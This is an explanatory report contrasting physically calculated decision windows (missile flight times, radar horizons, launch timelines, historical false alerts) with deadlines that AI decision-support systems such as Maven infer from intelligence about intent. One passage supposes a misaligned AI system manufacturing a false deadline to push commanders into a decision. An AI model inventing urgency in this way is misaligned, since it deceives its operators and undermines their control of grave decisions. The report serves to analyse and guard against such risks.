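# Physically grounded and model-asserted decision windows in military planning

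## What a decision window is and what sets its length

In military planning, a decision window is the time a commander has left to decide before some event overtakes the decision. Sometimes its length follows from measurements and the laws of motion, as when a radar detects an incoming missile and a computer calculates from its position and speed how many minutes remain before it lands. In other cases the length depends on a judgement about what other people mean to do, as when a commander reads in an AI-generated summary of intercepted messages, satellite images and reports of troop movements that the adversary will probably strike by dawn. In both cases the commander sees a time on a screen and has to decide before it passes.

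### Counting back from the event

The time until the event is always longer than the time for deciding. Some of it has gone before anyone knows that a threat exists, because sensors need time to register it. More goes on assessment, while analysts establish what the sensors have picked up and whether it is real. The commander also has to hold some back for execution, that is, for getting the order to the forces and letting them carry it out. The decision window is whatever remains, with the clock starting when the threat begins:

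*decision window = time until the event − (detection + assessment + execution)*

In a hypothetical example, an attack is expected to arrive 60 minutes after it begins. Detection takes 5 minutes, assessment 15 and execution 20, so the commander has 20 minutes to decide. If the attack actually arrives after 50 minutes, the commander has only 10, so an error of one sixth in the arrival time halves the window. Someone who wanted a hasty decision could also halve the time for deliberation by stating an arrival time ten minutes too early. If detection, assessment and execution together take longer than the time available, there is no window, and only a response approved beforehand could work.

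The subtraction follows a division made in a study of how to give a US president more time to decide on using nuclear weapons. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre, carried out the study at the request of Congress. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) divides such a decision into assessing the situation, developing and evaluating courses of action, and directing the force. Chambers and colleagues warn against treating these as consecutive steps. Much of the available time can go on moving back and forth between assessment and options, since a better grasp of what is happening changes which responses fit. The formula therefore gives a commander the total time available, but not the exact moment at which assessing stops and deciding begins.

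Execution time also depends on what the commander wants to do, so one event can leave several windows of different lengths. US land-based missiles and submarines on patrol can launch at very short notice, while bombers do not normally stand on alert and need time to get ready. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, give a conventional example. The US process for planning air strikes in advance, the joint air tasking cycle, takes 72 hours, and even when it works perfectly three or four days pass between guidance from higher headquarters and the strike. If a target will be gone in two days, the ordinary cycle leaves no window, and the commander has to fall back on late changes to the plan or on the few aircraft that wait on call for urgent tasks. (One of the two authors watched this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.)

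Software that shortened the cycle would therefore give commanders more time to think. Chambers and colleagues similarly argue that better displays could help a president understand a crisis sooner, leaving more minutes for deliberation. Better sensors add little time against missiles already in flight, because the flight time limits the total. According to Chambers and colleagues, even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes.

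### Three claims in one deadline

Anyone who tells a commander to decide by five o'clock is claiming that an event is coming, that it will come by a certain time, and that acting later will be worse than acting now. A countdown shows only the time, and people can easily accept the other two claims along with it.

They can be wrong independently of each other. Suppose radar correctly detects an attack on a few American missile silos and correctly predicts when it will arrive. Chambers and colleagues point out that the United States would still have hundreds of land-based missiles, along with its bombers and submarines, so there would be little pressure to fire the threatened missiles before they were lost. The pressure would be far greater, with the same warning time, if the attack were massive and had a good chance of success. That pressure depends on what the country still needs those missiles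 for, which radar can't measure. Chambers and colleagues would therefore have a president ask what is likely to happen if the window passes without a strike, and they insist that waiting always remains an option.

The dawn warning can go wrong in more ways. The adversary may have no plan to attack, or may plan to attack next week. Or the attack may come at dawn, but the recommended response, such as striking the adversary's airfields tonight, may do no more good than moving one's own aircraft out of reach.

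### Windows that leaders perceive

The IDA study defines a "constrained time window" as a situation in which the United States "may perceive a window of opportunity" to use nuclear weapons for some objective before its position worsens or an option disappears. The definition does not depend on duration. Such a window may last hours or a few days, and the study calls it highly constrained when it lasts a limited number of minutes.

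A study of pressure on presidents needs the words "may perceive" in its definition, because a president who believes that time is short will feel the pressure whether or not the belief is true. But with those words, the definition covers mistaken and invented windows as well as real ones.

Chambers and colleagues describe three circumstances in which such a window could open. The circumstances differ considerably in how firmly the window's end is fixed.

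- **Re-establishing deterrence.** The likeliest of the three is a regional war in which an adversary has already used nuclear weapons and the United States wants to deter it from using more. The pressure to answer within hours or days comes from the chance of further strikes, from a battlefield position that gets harder to reverse, and from political support that may waver. The authors say outright that there would be no clearly defined window here. Waiting gets riskier, but there is no moment after which it is too late.
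- **Limiting enemy forces.** The United States might want to destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons before the adversary can use them. How much time it had would depend on what it knew about the adversary's next move.
- **Using forces before they are destroyed.** This is the least likely case and the most dangerous. It mainly concerns missiles in fixed silos, which cannot move out of the way, though a president might also fear losing the means to send orders. The president would have minutes.

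The paper's discussion of the enemy's forces distinguishes explicit warning of an attack from ambiguous intelligence. Sometimes the United States might have explicit tactical warning that an adversary is about to fire, and the time limit would then be clear, potentially minutes or hours. In other circumstances, the paper says, intelligence about the adversary's intent and likely actions would be "far more ambiguous". Delay would still raise the probability of an attack, but the window would have no clear closing time. A footnote adds the case of a passing opportunity. Intelligence might indicate that North Korea is preparing to send its mobile launchers out of garrison to dispersed sites, where they would be harder to hit. Leaders may then perceive a window that closes when the launchers leave, although nobody has fired anything and leaders can only estimate when North Korea plans to move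 them.

The study relies on expert judgement from 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises. It acknowledges that many of its conclusions are subjective, and its ranking of the three circumstances by likelihood is best read with that in mind. The contrast between clear warning and ambiguous intent does not depend on this ranking or on AI. Human analysts estimated adversaries' intentions, and attached times to them, long before software did.

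### Decision-support systems in a headquarters

Decision-support systems now help prepare the estimate. A decision-support system is software that assembles information, assesses threats or proposes actions for a human who keeps the authority to decide. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe six functions of AI-based systems. Such a system takes in data of all sorts and keeps them in one continuously updated store; generates information suited to each user's job; lets users build their own displays and reports; automates steps in carrying out a decision; shares the common picture with other users; and connects directly to existing military systems, so nobody has to retype anything.

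The output depends on who is reading it. An officer directing artillery for an army corps might get a list of likely threats in order of priority, with the units best able to engage each one. A combatant commander, who leads all US forces in a region or for a function such as transport, might get a notice of unusual adversary behaviour, with an assessment of the risk and suggestions for deterrence. That notice could easily be extended to state a time of attack. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) already lists early warning of preparations for war among the uses proposed by governments and industry.

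A passing opportunity can also set a decision window. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which an analyst has picked a target from a ranked list and asked for ways to strike it. New intelligence then indicates that the target is preparing to move, so the analyst asks the system for options that use only the forces already on station. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the officers must weigh the risk that the target escapes against the greater risk to nearby civilians. They are considering the larger munition only because the target is believed to be leaving soon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and add that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover such systems.

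By late 2026 such software was in common use in the US military. The best-known example is Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed and the government owns. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, it had 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command held licences. In September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An agreement of 1 October then opened it to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, also reports defence officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

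The uses go beyond targeting. During the war with Iran, technical experts prototyped dozens of applications alongside US Transportation Command staff (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Other countries have their own systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments at the tactical and strategic levels.

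User numbers measure how widely the software is used, not how often a commander acts on a time that it supplied. Two developments suggest that this question will come up more often. First, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted by Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. A staff that doubts what it sees in Maven may therefore have fewer separate tools to turn to. Second, in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to connect AI agents with military users. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* says the project will start with decision-making and predictive targeting. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders structured options within seconds, according to Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon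 Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Officials say that humans will keep the decision on every target. These statements were made at the launch, and testing is still to come.

An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, with 97 percent rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs were rated viable. The vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand and the whole exercise lasted two weeks, so the result is little evidence of how the system would perform in a wartime headquarters with bad information. Still, 18 minutes is a lot in the subtraction above, and a commander could use them to deliberate. The extra time doesn't help if the officers reviewing the plan can't easily check it, a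 risk the same article raises, and the deadline is among the things they can't check.

### Two kinds of window, and the claim to test

Probasco and colleagues offer a way to sort these deadlines. They want extra scrutiny for any decision-support system that makes predictions, unless the predictions follow from well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, as in their example of calculating where a ballistic missile will land. They use the weather to show that physics alone is not quite enough, since weather obeys reasonably well-understood laws but can be reliably predicted only about a week ahead.

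Human decisions are harder to model than physical processes because observers see them only in part and understand them less well. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few tactical or operational models without a basis in physics had ever been adequately validated. More data would not remove all of the uncertainty, just as enough tosses will show that a coin is fair but not how it will land next. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University where Probasco works, lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions with this kind of uncertainty.

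A *physically grounded window* is a decision window whose end follows from known physical laws and measured quantities such as range, speed and flight path. A *model-asserted window* is one whose end an AI system infers from evidence about intent, behaviour or a passing opportunity. Because the distinction depends on what fixes the end, a window set by a missile's arrival time remains physically grounded even if machine learning helps to sort the radar returns. Expressing a guess about an enemy's plans as a countdown in seconds does not make it physically grounded. Many real windows are *mixed windows*, which rest on both measured quantities and inferred premises.

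A *manufactured deadline* is one that a person or system states to obtain a decision, not because the evidence supports it. An honest error does not count, however harmful. The source might be an officer who wants a plan approved, an enemy who feeds in false signals to provoke a rash move, or a *misaligned system*, an AI system that pursues aims other than those its operators intend. Rosen and Anderson-Samways include tampering and misalignment among the ways decision support could fail, though the evidence they cite comes from experiments with frontier models, not from systems in military service.

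The claim to test is that nobody can fake a physically grounded window without being detected, whereas a model-asserted window can be entirely invented without anyone noticing. The reasoning is that other instruments can contradict a false missile track, but no instrument measures intentions. Either half of the claim could be wrong independently. A forged track might go undetected long enough to force a decision, and an invented account of an enemy's plans might include details that staff could check in time.

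## How a deadline is calculated from flight time and closing speed

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes. After that it coasts, and gravity alone determines its path until it re-enters the atmosphere. Anyone who knows where it started, where it will land and how steeply it climbed can therefore calculate when it will arrive, using the equations astronomers use for planets and comets.

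### The flight time of a ballistic missile

The coasting missile follows part of an ellipse that has the centre of the Earth at one focus. The rest of the ellipse lies inside the Earth, so the missile hits the ground before completing an orbit. Many ellipses connect any two points on the surface. Calculations usually start with the one that needs the least speed, the *minimum-energy path*, because it gives a rocket its greatest range.

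Let R be the radius of the Earth (6,371 km) and let ψ be the range angle, which is the angle between the launch point and the target as seen from the Earth's centre. Half of the ellipse's longest diameter, the semi-major axis a, is then

*a = R(1 + sin(ψ/2)) / 2*

and the flight time t is

*t = √(a³/μ) · (π − β + sin β), where sin²(β/2) = (1 − sin(ψ/2)) / (1 + sin(ψ/2))*

The constant μ, about 398,600 km³/s², is a measure of the strength of the Earth's gravity. The square root is the time a satellite would take to complete a full orbit of that size, divided by 2π. The bracket accounts for the share of the orbit that lies above ground, and β is a helper angle that depends only on the range.

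For a range of 10,000 km, a quarter of the way around the world, ψ is almost exactly 90 degrees. The semi-major axis is about 5,437 km, and the square root is 635 seconds. β is 49 degrees, or 0.855 radians, which makes the bracket 3.04. Multiplying the square root by the bracket gives a flight time of 1,931 seconds, or about 32 minutes. At the top of its path the missile is about 1,320 km up, far higher than the International Space Station.

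Scientists know the Earth's size and gravity far more precisely than a commander needs. Errors in the range matter a little more. The calculated flight time is 30.2 minutes at 9,000 km and 34.0 minutes at 11,000 km, so misplacing the launch point by 100 km shifts the predicted arrival by roughly 12 seconds.

The assumed path matters much more. On the minimum-energy path, the missile begins to coast at 7.2 km per second, climbing at 22.5 degrees. With 1 percent more speed, it could reach the same target on a flatter path, at about 15 degrees, in a little under 28 minutes, or on a steeper path, at about 30 degrees, in 38 minutes. The times differ this much because the required speed barely changes with the angle near the minimum, so a little extra speed allows a wide range of angles.

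A figure of 32 minutes calculated before any launch depends on a forecast of how an adversary would fly the missile. The uncertainty shrinks once the engines have stopped and sensors have measured the missile's position, speed and direction, because the missile is then already on one of the possible paths.

### Why flatter paths are quicker

A missile on an ordinary path spends much of its time going up and coming down. On a *depressed trajectory*, it avoids most of this by turning towards the target early and staying low, so it covers less distance. This requires extra speed, so a missile can fly this way only if it has energy to spare and the target is closer than the missile's maximum range.

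A submarine near an enemy coast is in that situation. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) asked whether existing submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) could make such attacks without being redesigned. They used open sources to build a computer model of the American Trident II, treating the missile as a point that moves over a round, non-rotating Earth under gravity, thrust and air drag.

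The simulated missile took 12.5 minutes to travel 1,850 km on the standard path, which peaked at 450 km, and about 7 minutes on the depressed path, which peaked at about 120 km. The minimum-energy formula gives 11.2 minutes for this range. Most of the difference from 12.5 presumably comes from the powered climb, which only the simulation includes. Over 3,000 km, the depressed path took about 10 minutes. Gronlund and Wright found that a fully loaded Trident II flying a depressed path could generally cut its flight time to around 60 percent of the standard figure at ranges up to 4,000 km.

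Flattening the path further soon stops saving time. Over a range of 1,850 km, lowering the peak from 150 km to 120 km saves about 12 seconds. Lowering it to 90 km saves about 6 more, and lowering it again to 60 km saves nothing measurable, because drag from the thicker air cancels the gain from the shorter route. More speed helps somewhat. A Trident II carrying only one warhead would cover 3,000 km in 8.8 minutes, but it would heat up much more on re-entry.

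This sets a minimum for the deadline. If a screen showed a missile of this type arriving in three minutes from a submarine 1,850 km away, an officer with a table of flight times would know that either the time or one of the assumptions behind it was wrong. There is no comparable minimum for how soon an adversary might decide to attack.

Seven minutes mattered because, by the usual estimate, which Gronlund and Wright cite, American bombers on alert could get into the air 7 to 10 minutes after a submarine fired. They concluded that missiles on depressed trajectories could threaten bomber bases up to about 2,000 km away, and possibly up to 3,000 km. Missile silos were safer because a flat path makes a missile too inaccurate to destroy a hardened target unless its warhead can steer itself on the way down.

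In *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), CIA analysts thought that the Soviet Union would use standard trajectories for its submarine missiles rather than depressed ones, and that flight times would not come close to the theoretical minimum. A planner deciding in peacetime how quickly bombers must be able to take off has to rely on such a judgement, because radar can show the missiles' actual trajectory only after launch.

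### A missile below the horizon

A ship under attack from a missile that skims the sea has a different problem. The missile may have been flying for ten minutes, but the crew can use only the part of the flight that they can see. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a missile a few metres above the waves stays hidden until it is close. It comes into view at a distance, in kilometres, of about

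*d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)*

where h₁ is the height of the radar antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. Each term is the distance from one of the two to the horizon between them. Geometry alone would put 3.57 in place of 4.12. The larger number allows for the normal atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards and lets the radar see a little way past the geometric horizon.

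With an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is just under 28 km. Dividing this by the *closing speed*, the rate at which the gap between ship and missile shrinks, gives the warning time. A missile at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, leaves 92 seconds, while one at 900 leaves 31. Those figures assume a stationary ship. If the ship is heading towards the slower missile at 15 metres per second, about 30 knots, the closing speed rises to 315 and the crew lose around four seconds.

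Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Distance at first sight | Time at 300 m/s | Time at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 km | 92 s | 31 s |
| Missile at 2 m instead of 5 m | 24.3 km | 81 s | 27 s |
| Missile at 10 m instead of 5 m | 31.5 km | 105 s | 35 s |
| Air does not bend the radar waves | 23.9 km | 80 s | 27 s |
| Missile 10 percent faster than stated | 27.6 km | 84 s | 28 s |
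| Radar on an aircraft at 9,000 m | 400 km | 22 min | 7.4 min |

Errors in the heights have a reduced effect on the deadline because the formula takes their square roots. If a missile flies at less than half the expected height, the crew loses only 12 percent of their time. An error in speed changes the deadline almost proportionally. A crew that mistook a 900-metre-per-second missile for a 300-metre-per-second one would think they had three times as long as they did.

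The aircraft changes the answer more than anything else, though it does nothing to the missile. Where the defenders have put their sensors decides how much of a flight they get to use. (The horizon is also only an upper limit. Reflections from the waves can hide a small missile for some time after it has come into the line of sight.)

The decision window is what remains of each of these times after allowing for the crew to confirm the track and the defences to work. If, for illustration, those steps take 20 and 25 seconds, the captain has 47 seconds to decide how to respond to the slower missile but no time to decide about the faster one, so the captain must have authorised the defences against it in advance.

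The horizon has limited nuclear warning in the same way. Postol (2017), in *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze*, estimated that the United States would have about 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack and Russia 15 or less. Russia had less time, he wrote, because it could not monitor launches worldwide from space and had to wait for the missiles to rise above the horizon of its ground radars. Two countries facing the same type of missile over the same distance could therefore have very different amounts of warning.

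### From thirty minutes to seven

Most accounts of an attack on the United States start from a flight time of around 30 minutes for missiles fired from Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) adds that missiles from submarines near the coast might arrive in half that time. The time left for the president would depend on what others have to do first.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by an expert on American nuclear command and control, gives the most detailed public account. It sets out the sequence minute by minute for an incoming Russian missile. This report adds the right-hand column below to separate the steps determined by physics from those arranged by people.

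| Minutes after launch | What happens | What sets the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust | Physics and sensors |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Procedure |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and bring advisers into a conference | Procedure |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | Procedure |
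| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack | Physics and sensors |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Whatever time is left |
| 17–22 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order, and crews authenticate it | Procedure |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Engineering and policy |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | Physics |

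That leaves seven minutes for deliberation. For the first five, the radars are still confirming that there is an attack, so a president who wanted that confirmation before thinking about a response might have only two minutes.

Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, estimates that the president would have "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect the president to have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. These estimates may differ partly because they start counting deliberation at different points. Lewis subtracts the time spent establishing that the attack is real, and if the same time is subtracted from Blair's timeline, the two nearly agree.

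These are all reconstructions by people outside the chain of command, and nobody has tested the whole sequence in a real attack. Blair himself notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to get on the line in time, both in exercises and in real situations. The estimates run from two minutes to nearly ten, but they all start from about the same flight time and differ over the procedure.

On Blair's schedule, everything except the president's deliberation takes 20 minutes. If a missile took the flatter of the two faster paths calculated above and arrived four minutes early, the president's time to deliberate would fall from seven minutes to three. A submarine-launched missile that took 15 minutes would leave no time to deliberate, and one that took seven minutes, like the Trident on a depressed trajectory, would land before the briefing began.

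The president must decide by minute 17, ten minutes before the warheads land, because of a policy judgement that the land-based missiles should leave their silos before impact. American submarines and bombers do not depend on a decision by then. In Blair's timeline, the submarines begin to launch 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian missile does, and bombers based in the continental United States start firing cruise missiles or dropping bombs after 8 to 12 hours.

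According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States would have to finish the whole process in under 30 minutes if it wanted to retaliate before an attack had degraded its forces and command system. The service also describes a debate over whether to keep that option. Critics fear that haste could turn a false warning into a war, and say that a president who couldn't launch so quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

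The defenders are right that the rules allow delay, as the IDA study also emphasizes. But the critics worry about what a president would do with a clock running, and the option to delay doesn't answer that worry. On either view, a countdown to impact would start at about 30 minutes and depend only on the missile, while a countdown to the last moment for launching the silo missiles would start at 17 minutes and depend partly on a choice somebody made long before the attack.

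### Checking an official flight time from outside

In 2019 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the commander of US Strategic Command how long a Russian hypersonic glider would take to strike the United States. He answered that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon "could be half of that, depending on where it is launched from", or even less. On Blair's schedule, halving the flight time would leave the president no time to decide.

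A hypersonic glider launches on the same kind of rocket as a ballistic missile, then drops back into the upper atmosphere and glides to its target on aerodynamic lift, at more than five times the speed of sound for most of the way. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021), Cameron Tracy of the Union of Concerned Scientists and David Wright, by then at MIT, tested the claim about its speed with a computer model. The model used public information on the HTV-2, an experimental glider that the US military had flown.

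The most important input was the glider's lift-to-drag ratio, which Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, had estimated at 2.6 from Defense Department data on the test flights. Tracy and Wright used standard equations for the rocket's climb and the coast above the atmosphere, and took the pull-up into the glide from Acton's analysis. For the glide, they wrote six equations describing how gravity, lift, drag and the apparent centrifugal force of travelling around a curved Earth change the glider's speed, altitude, direction and position. A computer then solved these equations in small steps until the glider reached the ground.

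The comparison used a ballistic warhead of the same mass, launched on the same rocket, a Minotaur IV, and flown on both a minimum-energy path and a depressed one. This removed any advantage from a bigger rocket or a nearer launch site.

The glider began its glide about 10 minutes after launch and 3,100 km downrange, at 49 km altitude and 6.1 km per second. Drag then slowed it continuously. A glider that starts at 6 km per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km, while a ballistic warhead above the atmosphere meets almost no drag. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived a little sooner than a ballistic missile on a high minimum-energy path because its route was shorter. Drag made it arrive later than the same missile on a depressed path, and this gap widened with range. The glider needed about 25 minutes to travel from western Russia to the eastern United States.

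Tracy and Wright point out that the 15-minute figure fits a weapon launched much closer to the United States, and that a ballistic missile launched from there would also arrive sooner. The commander had compared a nearby glider with a distant ballistic missile. He did say that the time depended on where the weapon was launched from, so his answer is defensible as worded. But the question was about gliders, and a senator could easily have concluded that gliding made the flight time shorter.

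The second official claim came in 2020, when the Pentagon's head of research and engineering said that hypersonic missiles are at least 20 times dimmer than the targets that American infrared satellites could track. If the satellites couldn't see gliders, warning would come late, whatever the flight time. Tracy and Wright answered that the launch would be as bright as any other large rocket's. Air friction then heats the glider so strongly that one starting its glide at 6 km per second should remain visible to the older generation of American warning satellites for the first 19 minutes. The official had compared the glider's brightness with that of a rocket plume, but the relevant comparison was with the faintest object the satellites can detect.

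Their reply on visibility is less certain than their reply on speed, because the sensitivity of the newer satellites isn't public and they had to use figures for a hypothetical system from a 2004 American Physical Society study. A glider may also fade from view near the end of its flight and then turn. They calculated that after the newer type of satellite loses sight of it, the glider could still travel up to 400 km forward or 200 km to the side, so it might land anywhere in an area about the size of Pennsylvania. Ground radar should detect it again within a few hundred kilometres of its target.

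The model puts the HTV-2's range at 7,630 km, close to Acton's estimate of 7,500 km, but it also uses his lift-to-drag ratio and his account of the pull-up, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation of the model's flight times. Tracy and Wright acknowledge that the HTV-2's ratio was fairly low and that a better design would fly faster and farther. Such a glider might narrow the gap with the depressed missile, but it would still have to fly through air, and nothing in the model suggests that it could cut the journey from Russia to 15 minutes.

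Two people without access to secret data could thus check an official statement about a physical deadline, and anyone who doubts their answer can change an input and rerun the equations. But their paper appeared about two years after the testimony. Such a check helps a commander only if someone has already done it and the result is available when the warning comes.

Tracy and Wright also argue that the errors arose because defence officials shaped the public picture of hypersonic weapons to win support and money for building them. The incentives they describe are real, and both official comparisons favoured new programmes, but this does not show what any individual official intended.

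In a follow-up study of hypersonic gliders, Wright and Tracy found that ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads outperform them in many scenarios, and that a glider can lose a good deal of speed and range by turning in mid-flight. A glider that weaves on its way to a target will therefore tend to arrive later than one that flies straight, so the straight-line time is the cautious one for a warning officer to use.

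*Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2024) finds that these missiles take longer than long-range gliders to cover the same distance. A cruise missile's air-breathing engine runs for much of the flight and offsets the drag that slows a glider. But with the jet-type fuels that militaries want to use, such engines stop producing useful thrust above seven or eight times the speed of sound, and long-range gliders typically fly faster than that.

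The paper quotes an Air Force programme manager who expected a missile of this type to reach targets 900 to 1,100 km away within 10 to 12 minutes, at five to six times the speed of sound. Dividing the distances by the times gives about 1,500 metres per second. This is roughly five times the speed of sound at the altitude where these missiles fly, which is consistent with the quoted speed.

Dividing distance by speed shows whether a stated time is consistent with the other numbers, but not whether the missile carries enough fuel to cover that distance. The X-51A, the test vehicle behind the claim, ran its engine for 210 seconds on its longest flight, enough to cover about 300 km at that speed. The Congressional Budget Office puts the range of the missile that the Air Force is now developing at about 500 km.

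## How a physically calculated deadline can be false

A computer can calculate a missile's arrival time even when there is no missile. If it receives a launch point 10,000 km away and a matching speed and direction, it will calculate an arrival time of about 32 minutes, whether the data came from a radar, a training exercise or a broken circuit. The formula is correct in all three cases, and the result looks equally precise, because the precision comes from the equations rather than from evidence that the track is real.

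A track can be false because no object exists, because people or software have mistaken a harmless object for a missile, or because a real missile is heading somewhere else. The American warning system produced all three errors within eight months. Senators Hart and Goldwater's report to the Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), lists four alarms in 1979 and 1980 that led to a "threat assessment conference", a call that brings in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The system had never gone to the next step, which brings in the president.

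### Attacks that existed only in the computers

According to UPI (2019), at about 3 a.m. in Colorado on 9 November 1979, analysts at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs missile warning, saw hundreds of Soviet missiles on their monitors. The missiles were part of a test scenario, meant to look like an attack, that had somehow entered the live system. In *NORAD False Alarm*, a White House memorandum to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, Odom (1979) passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown reported that the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles and that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell they were false.

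The alarm ended because the infrared satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no missiles, though both systems were working normally. Officers at other command posts, who received some of this data directly, noticed the mismatch in less than a minute. Brown wrote that the conference judged the threat false within six minutes of the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD needed eight to reach its assessment. The two accounts may measure from different starting or ending points.

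Six or eight minutes was long enough for people to act. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he had reason to reassure the president.

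The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a second-hand account of a false alarm from a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House aide. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, called Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

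Nobody established exactly what had gone wrong. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had meanwhile told Carter, too confidently, that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how test data entered the warning system as real data twice in two days the following March. On 5 March, the computer at a radar not yet in service matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff caught both errors immediately, partly because they knew tests were under way.

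The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. At 2:26 a.m. in Washington, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch, and ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command post began receiving its own reports of submarine missiles.

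The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could turn into 002 or 200. NORAD had no display that showed what it was sending.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts had received different numbers. But the procedure was already under way, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack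 reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

A random fault tends to be recognizable as a fault. Three clues exposed the chip failure, but only the lack of sensor detections would clearly have exposed a realistic false attack sent identically to every screen. Anyone forging a missile attack would therefore imitate the 1979 scenario rather than the chip's errors.

### Real objects and mistaken tracks

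On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a piece of a rocket in a low orbit, about to fall back to Earth. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* recounts that the warning station registered it as a submarine-launched missile, and the system reported a launch and an impact. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom at four in the morning, and he later told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had detected a real object, but the deadline was false because the object was not a missile.

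The best-known case of mistaken identity occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. By his own later account, he reported a false alarm after about five minutes. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles coming from America. They still detected nothing once any missiles would have risen above the horizon, which confirmed that the alarm was false. Investigators traced it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Much of this account rests on the recollections of Petrov and other officers, so its timings are less certain than those in Brown's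 memorandum.

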